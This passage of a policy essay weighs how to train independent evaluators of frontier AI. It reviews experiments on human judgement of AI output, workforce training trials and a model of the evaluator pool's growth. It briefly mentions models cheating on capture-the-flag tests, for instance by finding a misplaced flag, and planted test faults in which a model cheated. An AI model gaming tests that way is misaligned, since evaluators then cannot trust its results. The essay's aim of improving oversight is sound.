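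A recent reanalysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), is less favorable. It compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the last three tournaments and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy, although the trained newcomers' written explanations used more of the reasoning that the module taught. The sample was smaller than the full one, so the reanalysis could have missed a modest gain. Still, it suggests that people can learn to write like good forecasters without forecasting much better, so grading trainee evaluators on their reports could overstate how much their judgement has improved.

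About two-thirds of the volunteers had some graduate education, so they resembled AI evaluators more than most participants in retraining trials do. Like the volunteers, evaluators have to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. But the forecasting questions had clear answers within months, so the researchers could score the forecasts, whereas an evaluator may never find out whether a risk estimate was right.

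### Feedback on judgements about AI output

Researchers have also tested whether people can learn to recognize AI-written text. Evaluators rarely need to do this, but it involves judging a model's output from subtle signs, and the researchers know the right answers.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each pair with one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Nobody told the participants what to look for. A randomly chosen group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the control group saw only their total at the end. The feedback group picked the human passage 65 percent of the time and the control group 55 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each further pair raised the feedback group's odds of a correct answer by about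 5 percent, while the control group did not improve.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Both groups were equally confident on average, but when people felt completely sure of an answer, those in the control group were wrong more than half the time, while those who had received feedback were usually right. Many people in the control group assumed that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, an assumption that people with feedback relied on less. For oversight, this improvement in calibration may matter more than the ten-point gain in accuracy, because an evaluator who knows when a judgement is unreliable can ask for a second opinion.

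The experiment used only one model, and it took place in one sitting, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts. Earlier training without continuous feedback had done less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that it raised people's accuracy on text from GPT-3, a much older model, to only about 55 percent. Milička and colleagues add that the earlier work tried three kinds of instruction, and only practice with examples had a significant effect.

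Training can also make people too suspicious. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* randomly assigned 184 people to either a short training session on AI-made faces or an untrained control group. The trained group was 2.8 percentage points more accurate afterwards. Its members got better at spotting artificial faces but worse at recognizing real ones.

Evaluators could have the same problem, which would create a lot of extra work where real faults are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and that a course raises an evaluator's detection rate from 60 to 80 percent but also raises the false alarm rate from 2 to 5 percent. The evaluator would find two more faults and raise about 30 more false alarms, each of which somebody would have to investigate.

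### Practiced users and specialists

Some people recognize AI-written text very well without any formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The five who often used AI for writing or editing detected 93 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the human ones. The four who seldom or never used it for writing detected 57 percent and wrongly flagged 52 percent, which is close to guessing, though they were nearly as confident. Across 300 articles in five experiments, the majority vote of the five experienced users was wrong only once.

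The researchers found one outstanding judge first and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, so their results don't show that practice produced this skill. People who already judge prose well may be more likely to take up such work. In the Czech experiment, how often people used AI made no detectable difference. Editing AI text every day may teach more than casual use does, but nine people are too few to settle the question.

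Natural ability matters in some tasks. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition were better at identifying artificial faces than 381 people with typical ability. Evaluator training programs could therefore test applicants on realistic tasks before admitting them, since a good judge may not have the best résumé.

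Specialists are harder to test, because their own opinions often serve as the right answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five AI models had answered medical questions correctly. They agreed 80 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa takes into account:

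kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two physicians agree on 80 percent of answers and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. The measured values ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, which researchers usually call moderate to substantial agreement. The physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were.

Experts can fail to agree on more open-ended work. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans that AI systems had written for a lung cancer study. Two experts' scores for the same plan differed more, on average, than the scores of the two kinds of AI system being compared. The paper recommends rater training and shared examples of good and bad plans. These would probably make scores more consistent, but raters can also learn to make the same mistake. A training program for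 evaluators would have to show that its graduates judge correctly as well as agree with each other, at least where the correct answer can be established independently.

### When AI help makes a judge more accurate

Evaluators increasingly have to judge work they could not have done themselves. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people spread over five versions of the experiment. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, and each had two possible answers. People were right 41 percent of the time before they read a debate and 58 percent afterwards. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer in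 half of the cases, and their accuracy stayed at about 50 percent.

Debate probably helped, but the 16-point rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group was less accurate than guessing at the start, so some of the rise may have been a return toward 50 percent. After the help, the debate group was about 9 points more accurate than the group with a single adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points.

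Combining several people's judgements worked better. When small groups read a debate and then voted, with more confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy. This is a reason for an oversight body to collect evaluators' judgements separately before they meet.

Reading a debate did not clearly help people answer a different question on the same topic. They answered 58 percent of these questions correctly, with a plausible range of 49 to 67 percent. Debates may therefore help people judge the answer being debated without making them better at judging other answers.

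In practice, an AI adviser is right far more often than half the time, which makes its mistakes harder to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could consult a model that was right 75 percent of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. After talking to it, they answered 71 percent correctly, up from about 55 percent but below the 75 percent they would have scored by copying its answer every time.

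But a person who always copies the model would never catch a mistake, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Recchia and colleagues also showed half the participants the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but those participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, seeing arguments for both answers helps evaluators where they most need it.

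In their second study, which gave people much more time, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read the model's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which the model had written. Those with the list answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Online research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for one of the model's claims took it as support for the whole answer. Paying a bonus for correct answers did not prevent this.

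Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time on average. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, and two scored below 60 percent. Recchia and colleagues trained an AI model on records of the two best researchers' searches, but it did no better than when they just asked it the questions. Nobody has yet tried teaching the two researchers' methods to other people.

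These experiments used models from 2023. Current models have more knowledge, so evaluators can rely less on knowledge the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together did better than either alone. They concluded that participants had probably answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model, an approach that becomes less useful as models improve.

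It may help evaluators to record their own opinion before they see the AI's. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone, then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by two points or more. The instructions warned the experts to verify the AI's scores. The first round recorded each expert's unaided opinion, and the 26 planted errors tested how well the experts caught the AI's mistakes.

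Another approach is to accept the AI's rating when the AI is confident and have people rate the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) explored this with 475 human raters. This approach saves people's time, but nobody would check the AI's confident mistakes.

### Skill that has to survive a new model

The freelancers in Russell and colleagues' study faced an unplanned test when OpenAI released o1-pro, a new kind of reasoning model, partway through. The table shows the percentage of AI-written articles that each of the five experienced users detected:

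| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised as human writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 97 | 80 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 87 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Four of the five judges did well on the new model, o1-pro. The exception was the third, who had taken informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro could write informally. The second judge did worse on Anthropic's Claude and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in that round. That judge relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, and Claude overuses different ones. Skill seems to carry over better to new models when people know many signs and look for what a human writer would do. An evaluator who has learned one model's patterns may likewise miss the next model's, so a team whose members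 look for different things is safer than any one of them.

Software detectors show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) trained detectors on earlier versions of AI models, then tested them on scientific abstracts rewritten by newer versions. Detection stayed above 85 percent for 18 of the 20 new versions, but was 27 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. People learn differently from software, but their good results on most new versions wouldn't guarantee good results on the rest either.

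Experienced users can also misjudge when to trust a system after an update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites research in which the joint accuracy of people and AI fell sharply after an update and recovered as people learned how the new version behaved. Evaluators' judgement matters most in the weeks after a release, so they would need early access to practise on the new model before it reaches the public.

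Some skills become obsolete as models improve. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can now recognize AI-written prose about as well as commercial detectors when simply asked to, and that they are still improving. A long course in spotting AI prose would have prepared people for a task that a model can now do with one prompt. Evaluator training is more likely to stay useful when it teaches people how to check a claim or design a fair test, since those skills don't depend on one generation of models.

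### Answers that a computer can check

Answers to some questions can be checked without relying on human judgement. For example, a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software then checks every step.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Software would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by two is larger than a million, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. Real errors of this kind are harder to see. For example, a definition might leave out the difficult cases, and the software would then certify a much weaker result than the author announced.

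Evaluators face the same problem with automatically scored tests. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, software can confirm that a model found the hidden text, but an evaluator has to work out whether the model broke in or found a copy left in the wrong folder. Someone must also decide how well success on a puzzle predicts the ability to attack real networks. Automatic scoring therefore shifts the need for training toward designing tests and interpreting results. It helps much less with an auditor's questions, such as whether a company's reasons for releasing a model are convincing.

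### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have trained people as evaluators of frontier AI and then measured the faults they found. The forecasting and text experiments make it plausible that training, especially practice with quick feedback, would help, but they can't show by how much.

Such a trial would not have to be large. A fellowship could draw lots among 100 suitable applicants, train 50 of them, and give everyone the same set of transcripts and evaluation reports. Some would contain planted faults, such as a broken tool or a model that cheated, and others would be sound, so that the markers could count false alarms. If people's detection rates typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the effect of training would be:

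1.96 × 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 8 percentage points

With the same 100 people, the margin of error for an effect on employment could be almost 20 percentage points. A direct test of judgement is more precise because each person provides many judgements but only one employment outcome. The test would also take days instead of years, and the organizers could repeat it when the next model came out to see whether the skill had lasted.

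Planted faults would represent only known kinds of failure. The organizers could make the test more realistic by including old transcripts with real faults that the original evaluators missed and others found later.

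## What the effective programs had in common

There has been no trial of evaluator training, so its designers have to learn from programs for other jobs. The table compares programs that assigned places by lottery. It includes two that trained people for skilled manual work: the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership (WRTP), run by employers and unions in Milwaukee, and Accelerated Training for Illinois Manufacturing (ATIM). "Extra credentials" is how many percentage points the program added to the share of people with a credential. It only roughly measures the service contrast, because the studies counted different credentials. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

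| Program | Who got in | Length | Practice on real tasks | Employers' role | Extra credentials | Cost per person | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Aged 18–24, screened for motivation | 1 year | 6-month internship | Took interns, paid 59% of cost | 21 | $28,290 | Earnings up 30% in year 7 |
| Per Scholas | Low-income adults, tested; overqualified turned away | 15 weeks | No placement in the model | Helped shape courses | 46 | $5,754 | Earnings up 14% in year 7 |
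| Project QUEST | Low-income adults with high school | 1–3 years | — | Took referrals | 26 | $11,700 plus college costs | Earnings up 20% in year 9 |
| ATIM | Adults, higher test scores preferred | — | Some internships | — | 55 | — | Earnings up 28% in year 2 |
| WRTP | Low-income adults, screened | 2–8 weeks | — | Requested courses | — | — | Earnings up about 28% in year 2 |
| Madison Strategies | Low-income adults, tested | 2–32 weeks | No placement in the model | Advised on courses | 25 | $5,200–$6,700 | Early earnings gain, then faded |
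| Towards Employment | Low-income adults, tested | 2–32 weeks | No placement in the model | Talks to trainees | 27 | $5,200–$6,700 | Early earnings gain, then faded |
| St. Nicks Alliance | Low-income adults, tested | 5–12 weeks | No placement in the model | Contact through staff | 31 | $5,200–$6,700 | No earnings gain detected |
| Health Profession Opportunity Grants | People with low incomes | Mostly short | — | — | 13 | — | No earnings gain detected |
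| Ready to Work | Long-term unemployed, many with degrees | 9–18 weeks | 1–4 weeks on average | Small | 10–22 at three of four sites | — | No lasting earnings gain detected |
| TechHire and sister program | Young adults and parents, little screening | 3 months–2 years | Few internships | Reluctant to hire | 19 | — | No earnings gain detected |
| Workforce Investment Act funds | Job center users | About 5 months | — | Small | 5 | — | No earnings gain detected |
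| Dare IT mentoring | Self-taught women, chosen by mentors | 4 months, weekly | None set | Staff volunteered as mentors | — | — | Technology jobs up 15 points |
| Dare IT Challenges | Self-taught women, skills unchecked | 14 weeks | Six assignments | Set the assignments | — | $15 | Technology jobs up 11 points |
| California nursing | Students with science courses | 2 years | — | — | 59 (licenses) | — | Earnings up 44% for those who enrolled |

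### Six possible explanations

Most of the programs that raised earnings screened applicants, but St. Nicks did too. Screening alone can't explain the earnings gains, because the control groups had passed the same screening. It could still help indirectly, if it picks people who benefit more from the training than others would, or if employers trust graduates because they know the program is selective. Selecting finely among applicants seems unnecessary, since the California nursing program had a large effect without it.

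Nearly all the programs, including the ones that failed, taught occupational skills. The choice of occupation explains more of the difference in their results. Katz and colleagues looked up average pay in the jobs that WorkAdvance participants most often took within each target sector. At Per Scholas, these were computer support and network administration, which paid about $49,000 and $63,000 a year. At St. Nicks, they were pest control and hazardous waste removal, which paid about $27,000 and $33,000. The most common job at Towards Employment, personal care aide, paid $13,000.

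But the programs probably did more than move people into a target sector. If that had been the only benefit, each move would have had to raise earnings by about $10,500 a year, while people in the control group who worked in the target sectors earned only about $5,000 more than those who did not. The programs may also have helped people get better jobs within the sector, or taught skills that raised their pay elsewhere. A program for evaluators has a different aim, but it can also train people for the wrong job, such as monitoring keyword lists.

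Long internships may help, but a program can succeed without them. Year Up offered the most paid work experience and had one of the largest effects on earnings. But Per Scholas did well without a standard placement, and WRTP's courses were too short to include much work experience.

WRTP had close ties to employers and built courses around requests from particular companies, while TechHire's ties were weak. Madison Strategies, an exception to the pattern, added material to a machining course after local employers described the skills they needed (Schaberg 2020, *Meeting the Needs of Job Seekers and Employers*), but its earnings gain had faded by the third year. Nurses may need less help from a training provider to reach employers, because their license already shows that they are qualified.

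Experience looks important among the sector-focused programs, though the evidence is inconclusive. MDRC notes that WRTP and Per Scholas had both been running for at least three years before their first trial. But researchers often choose established programs that look promising, and weaker ones may have closed before anyone could study them. Challenges was new and still raised employment in technology. Within WorkAdvance, the three providers with less experience of the model had larger estimated effects on later participants than on earlier ones. Two of them had switched to training people first, but St. Nicks had not, so the switch may not explain all of the improvement. The differences between earlier and later participants were too uncertain to settle this.

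A control group with few alternatives comes closest to being a necessary condition. No American program in the table that increased credentials by less than 20 points raised earnings. But a large increase did not guarantee higher earnings. St. Nicks raised credentials by 31 points and Bridge to Employment, a health care program in San Diego, by 29, and neither had a detectable effect on earnings after three years.

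The effects of the other features are hard to separate because programs usually combined them. J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* lists screening, occupational training, career preparation, personal support and employer ties as the combination behind the most effective programs. St. Nicks used the same combination. Experienced providers also tend to have closer employer ties, since getting to know employers takes time. No trial has tested these features separately by assigning them at random to otherwise identical programs, and with so few programs, some of the patterns could be due to chance.

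### How typical the successes are

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) collects 857 estimates from 207 studies of employment programs. About half of the estimates concern training, and the rest concern job search help, subsidized jobs and combinations of these. More than half of the estimates come from Germany, Denmark, Sweden and France.

| Time since the program ended | Estimates showing a significant benefit | Average effect on employment | Median effect |
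|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 40% | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 1 to 2 years | 52% | 5.4 points | 3.0 points |
| More than 2 years | 61% | 8.7 points | 4.9 points |

Benefits are therefore fairly common, but large ones are not. A few very successful programs pull the averages well above the medians. Of the estimates for the first year, 18 percent show significant harm.

The table overstates how much effects grow, because each row covers different studies. When Card and colleagues followed the same programs over time, the average effect rose between the first and second periods and then leveled off. Training accounted for the rise, while the effects of job search help stayed about the same. People in training often stop looking for work, so they start out behind and need time to catch up. A fellowship that counts jobs only a few months after graduation could miss much of its effect.

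Programs that lasted more than nine months did no better than shorter ones. The comparison is between different programs serving different people, so it doesn't show that Project QUEST could have trained nurses in half the time. Still, a longer evaluator course would need some justification beyond its length. Effects also varied widely among programs of the same type, even in the most precise studies, so the averages don't reliably predict how any one program will do.

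Having a job is also an incomplete measure of success, since the lasting gain at Per Scholas came from better jobs. Almost everyone who applies to an evaluator fellowship will have some job later, so the useful outcome to measure is whether they work as evaluators.

Card and colleagues also found that programs tended to have larger effects in recessions. Employers may value training more when they can be choosy. But trained people may also take scarce jobs from the comparison group, which would make a program look better than it is.

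### Displacement in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured this directly in a French program. Private agencies gave intensive job search help to people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work for months. An agency received a quarter of its fee when someone enrolled, 40 percent when that person found a job lasting at least six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later.

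The experiment used two lotteries. The first set the share of eligible people who would get an offer in each of 235 local job markets: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second picked who got the offers. The researchers could then compare people who missed out with similar people in places where nobody got an offer.

Among people who were out of work at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely after eight months to have a long-term job than those without one in the same area. But the people who missed out were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the program. The gain from an offer, compared with having no program at all, was therefore:

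2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points

An ordinary trial would have reported only the 2.5 points. Even that advantage disappeared within a year.

Evidence of displacement is weaker for the whole sample than for some subgroups. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it did not clearly grow as more people in an area got offers. Losses were larger and clearer in weak job markets, and J-PAL puts them at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets. Crépon and colleagues also found larger losses in occupations where eligible people competed mainly with one another.

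Their explanation depends on how many vacancies there are for each unit of search effort:

market tightness = vacancies ÷ total search effort

Suppose 100 people are looking for work, each with one unit of effort, and employers have 50 vacancies. Tightness, the number of vacancies per unit of effort, is 0.5. If a program doubles the effort of half the job seekers, total effort rises to 150 and tightness falls to 0.33. The other half then have a worse chance of finding work unless employers create more jobs, which is less likely in a recession, when weak demand limits hiring. When employers want more staff than they can find, more search effort helps fill jobs that would have stayed empty.

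### Whether displacement matters for evaluators

For senior evaluators, displacement is probably small at present, because someone trained to METR's standard can take a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. Katz and colleagues likewise expect less displacement from programs that teach skills employers need. The French program, by contrast, mostly changed how people looked for work and did little to change their skills.

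When a budget fixes the number of junior posts, a course might improve the choice of recruits, but it would not add any evaluators.

Katz and colleagues also argue that people who miss out on a good job because a program's graduate got it can often find a similar one elsewhere. This makes displacement less harmful to them, but it doesn't help oversight if an engineer who is turned down for a job at METR joins an AI company instead.

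A lottery for a single fellowship could hide displacement because its winners and losers would apply to many of the same employers, just as the French job seekers competed mainly with one another. The French design would be hard to repeat because evaluators don't work in hundreds of separate local markets. Asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired, as Thomas-Walters suggests, would be more practical.

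### A design for training evaluators

The evidence favors paid courses of three to four months for people who already have a relevant profession, with each course preparing them for a particular evaluator's job. Evaluating AI models' hacking ability and auditing company records, for instance, would need separate courses.

| Part of the design | What rests on trials | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
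| Find employers with open posts before choosing the curriculum | Per Scholas and WRTP raised earnings with courses that employers had helped shape | Employer involvement caused part of the gain, and evaluation organizations can spare the time |
| Admit capable people who are unlikely to enter the field soon | Per Scholas turned away overqualified applicants; in Poland, choosing the best prospects did little better than choosing at random | A security engineer with no AI contacts gains more than a published AI safety researcher |
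| Keep the course to three or four months | Per Scholas succeeded with 15 weeks | Experienced people can learn enough evaluation in that time |
| Pay participants | Year Up paid a stipend, but no trial tested it separately | Professionals need pay to leave a good job |
| Give them real evaluation tasks with quick feedback | Challenges raised employment; feedback improved judgements about AI text | The same methods improve judgements about frontier models |
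| Provide a weekly mentor from the field | Dare IT's mentoring raised employment | Senior evaluators would be equally useful mentors and have the time |

Placements at independent evaluation organizations would be a valuable addition where experienced staff can supervise trainees, although Year Up's trial could not isolate the effect of its internships. Judging from other professions, training someone to lead an audit would take longer and should probably include supervised audits.

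The program should also choose by lottery among applicants it would be happy to admit. Soon after the course, it should give both those admitted and those turned away a test with planted faults, then check who is working as an evaluator one, two and three years later.

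## How fast the pool could grow

Even a well-designed course adds fewer evaluators than it graduates, and some of the field's most experienced people have to teach it. A simple calculation shows how much this slows growth:

next year's evaluators = this year's − leavers + people who would enter anyway + trainees × (chance of entering with training − chance without it)

The size of the evaluator pool can be calculated with a version of the formula that economists use for engineers, which is described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. This year's workforce equals last year's, minus those who left, plus new entrants. Splitting the entrants into two groups shows what training contributes.

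Suppose that 300 people a year take a course that works as well as Dare IT's mentoring did in Poland, where 42 percent of participants soon had a technology job, compared with 29 percent of the control group. Of the 300, 126 become evaluators, but 87 would have done so anyway:

300 × (0.42 − 0.29) = 39 added specialists

Suppose the field has 1,000 evaluators outside the AI companies, 200 leave each year, and 200 newcomers would arrive each year without any course. These are invented round numbers, and 1,000 is many times METR's staff. With the course, the field has 1,039 evaluators after a year. A planner who added all 126 graduates to the usual 200 newcomers would expect 1,126, because 87 of the graduates are already counted among those newcomers.

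The figure of 39 is uncertain because the Polish trial's margin of error allows for anything from about 6 to 72 added specialists. Jobs for evaluators are also much scarcer than the technology jobs the trial counted, so a real course would probably add fewer.

If the course adds 39 specialists every year, the total grows by less than that after the first year, because earlier graduates leave the field too. If 20 percent leave each year, 131 of the 195 specialists added over five years are still in the field at the end. At that rate, the total could never pass 195 however long the course ran, because 39 people would then leave each year, as many as the course adds.

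### Teachers from the same pool

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 evaluators are experienced enough to teach. Each takes three trainees and gives them two days a week for four months. During that time, these 100 people do 40 percent less of their usual work, which probably includes leading audits and designing the hardest tests. The teaching costs the field:

100 teachers × 0.4 × ⅓ year ≈ 13 evaluator-years

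If each new evaluator at first does half as much as an experienced colleague, the 39 added specialists do the work of 19.5 experienced evaluators. At that rate, they make up for the lost work about eight months after the course ends, or a year after it began. If they need four months to find a job, they make up for it 16 months after the course began.

The 87 people who would have entered anyway may also put off starting work for four months to take the course. At the same half rate, the field would then lose a further 14.5 evaluator-years, more than it loses to teaching. Making up both losses would take about 17 months after the course instead of eight. Admitting people who are unlikely to enter the field soon without the course would avoid much of the loss from delay.

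Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if a beginner's work could replace a senior evaluator's. A new graduate can't take over an audit that is on hold while its leader teaches. For companies and auditors with a deadline a few months away, as in the White House accord, a new training program will probably reduce the amount of work they can finish in time.

Dare IT was also short of teachers. Its mentors were mostly women in mid-level technology jobs, and Athey and Palikot report that there were too few such women to recruit many more. Its staff also had to keep track of every mentoring pair and resolve conflicts. Challenges needed far less expert time because participants learned mainly from one another. The 300 places in Challenges were oversubscribed within four hours, and Dare IT later ran a second edition in Ukrainian with new subjects such as software testing.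 Dare IT still capped the number of places so participants would get enough support.

With the 9-point gain from Challenges, training 300 people would yield 27 added specialists instead of 39 and take a small fraction of the teachers' time. The gap between the two programs could easily be due to chance. Group teaching may work less well for evaluation, because somebody has to notice when a trainee misreads a transcript. Exercises with planted faults would help, because the organizers already know the answers and trainees could mark one another's work.

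Graduates can eventually teach as well, but this speeds up growth only a little. If one evaluator in ten can teach, the 131 extra evaluators after five years would include 13 new teachers. They could take 39 more trainees a year, which would add about five specialists.

### Departures to AI companies

The next table shows how large the field would be after five years if one assumption at a time is halved or doubled. The teachers' total time stays the same, so a two-month course lets each teacher take two groups a year.

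| Assumption | Evaluators after five years |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 20% leave each year, three trainees per teacher, four-month course | 1,131 |
| 10% leave each year | 1,569 |
| 40% leave each year | 629 |
| Six trainees per teacher | 1,262 |
| Three trainees for every two teachers | 1,066 |
| Two-month course | 1,262 |
| Eight-month course | 1,066 |

Departures matter most, because they affect all 1,000 evaluators, while the course adds only 39 a year. Reducing the leaving rate from 20 to 16 percent would keep 40 people in the field in the first year, about as many as the course adds. In a field of 500, the rate would have to fall to about 12 percent to have the same effect. The figures for larger groups and shorter courses are optimistic, since they assume that each trainee benefits as much as before, but Challenges shows that the number of trainees per teacher can far more than double.

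There seem to be no published figures on how many evaluators leave for AI companies, so the 20 percent is a guess. Those who leave may still test models, but not as independent evaluators. Losing a teacher is worse, because the field also loses three training places a year, which would have added about 0.4 specialists. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would discourage some of these moves.

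The most capable evaluators may be the hardest to keep. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used American surveys that include an aptitude test. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at age 24, but no more likely to by age 40. Deming and Noray attribute this to fast learners gaining most in careers where knowledge accumulates, because much of what people learn in technical jobs goes out of date. This could explain why evaluators leave for slower-changing fields, but not why they move to AI companies.

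### How engineers responded to shortages

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman described how an occupation with long training can swing between shortage and glut after demand suddenly rises. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates his model with the founding of NASA in 1958. Employers wanted more engineers at once, but new ones took about four years to train, so pay jumped and employers complained of a shortage. Kuehn and Salzman add that employers can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, which pushes pay up further. The high pay attracted so many students that, when they graduated, there were more engineers than employers would hire at that pay. Pay fell, and people began to talk of a glut. Fewer students then enrolled, and the cycle started again.

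Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that students are more farsighted than this. Enrollment responded strongly to career prospects, and a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fitted the American data reasonably well. A student who sees that many others are already enrolled may choose another subject, which makes the swings smaller. They concluded that governments shouldn't subsidize technical training ahead of demand unless governments know more about future demand than students and employers do.

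That is a serious objection to paying for hundreds of evaluators before anyone has agreed to hire them. But governments can create the demand themselves by making audits compulsory. A law with a firm starting date would give potential evaluators and training providers better evidence of future demand than a subsidy would. Ryoo and Rosen also studied a market in which most employers wanted engineers for their own projects, whereas much of the benefit of independent evaluation goes to the public.

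### Skills and tests that go out of date

Technical workers have to keep learning throughout their careers. Deming and Noray compared online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, matching jobs by occupation, employer and city. In computing and mathematical occupations, 47 percent of the 2019 advertisements asked for at least one skill that had been missing or very rare in 2007. About 16 percent of the 2007 ones listed a skill that had nearly disappeared by 2019. In technical jobs, employers asked for new skills about as often when they wanted 12 years of experience as when they were hiring beginners.

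The effect on pay was gradual. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers, and still earned 33 percent more at age 50. Losing one skill doesn't have to lower pay much either. Deming and Noray cite research showing that demand for skills in Adobe Flash, a web animation tool, collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting it. Programmers' pay held up because they quickly learned other skills.

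Evaluators have to cope with much faster change, as AISI's cyber ranges show. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI has since built harder ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

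Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network had a configuration error. Still, AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

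Someone who began a four-month course in April and then spent four months looking for a job would have started work in December. By then, models had solved both the range that was news in April and its much harder successor. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, the tasks would become about three times as long during those eight months:

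2^(8 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.3

Over a two-year degree, they would become about 34 times as long. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and some of the estimates behind it are based on very few tasks.

Longer tasks also mean more work for evaluators. To establish how hard its tasks are, AISI timed human experts completing more than a third of them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By the spring, the two newest models could do nearly all of those. If they were replaced with week-long tasks, timing each one would take a week of an expert's time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports in a November update that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training,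 which would take up still more of their time.

Zero Energy shows how quickly a test, as opposed to a skill, can become obsolete. The people who built the test can use much of what they know to build the next one, if they have time to study how the models got in. Evaluators who don't get that time may fall behind, which affects the field much as departures do. If 10 percent of those who stay fall behind each year, the field loses 28 percent of its up-to-date evaluators a year instead of 20 percent. After five years it has about 880, fewer than it started with, even though the course runs every year. Keeping existing evaluators up to date could therefore matter more than training new ones.

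### Converting people from other professions

Employers can find evaluators sooner if they recruit people who already have most of the skills rather than wait for beginners to train. The National Academy of Engineering points out that skilled-worker visas let American employers bring in trained engineers within about a year, instead of waiting four years for new graduates. Security experts, biologists and auditors could likewise move into AI evaluation after a short course.

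A conversion course could produce fewer evaluators than an ordinary course and still add more people to the pool. Suppose that 300 security engineers take one and 20 percent become evaluators, but only 2 percent would have done so without it. The course produces 60 evaluators, 54 of whom are added specialists. The ordinary course in the earlier example produces 126 evaluators but adds only 39.

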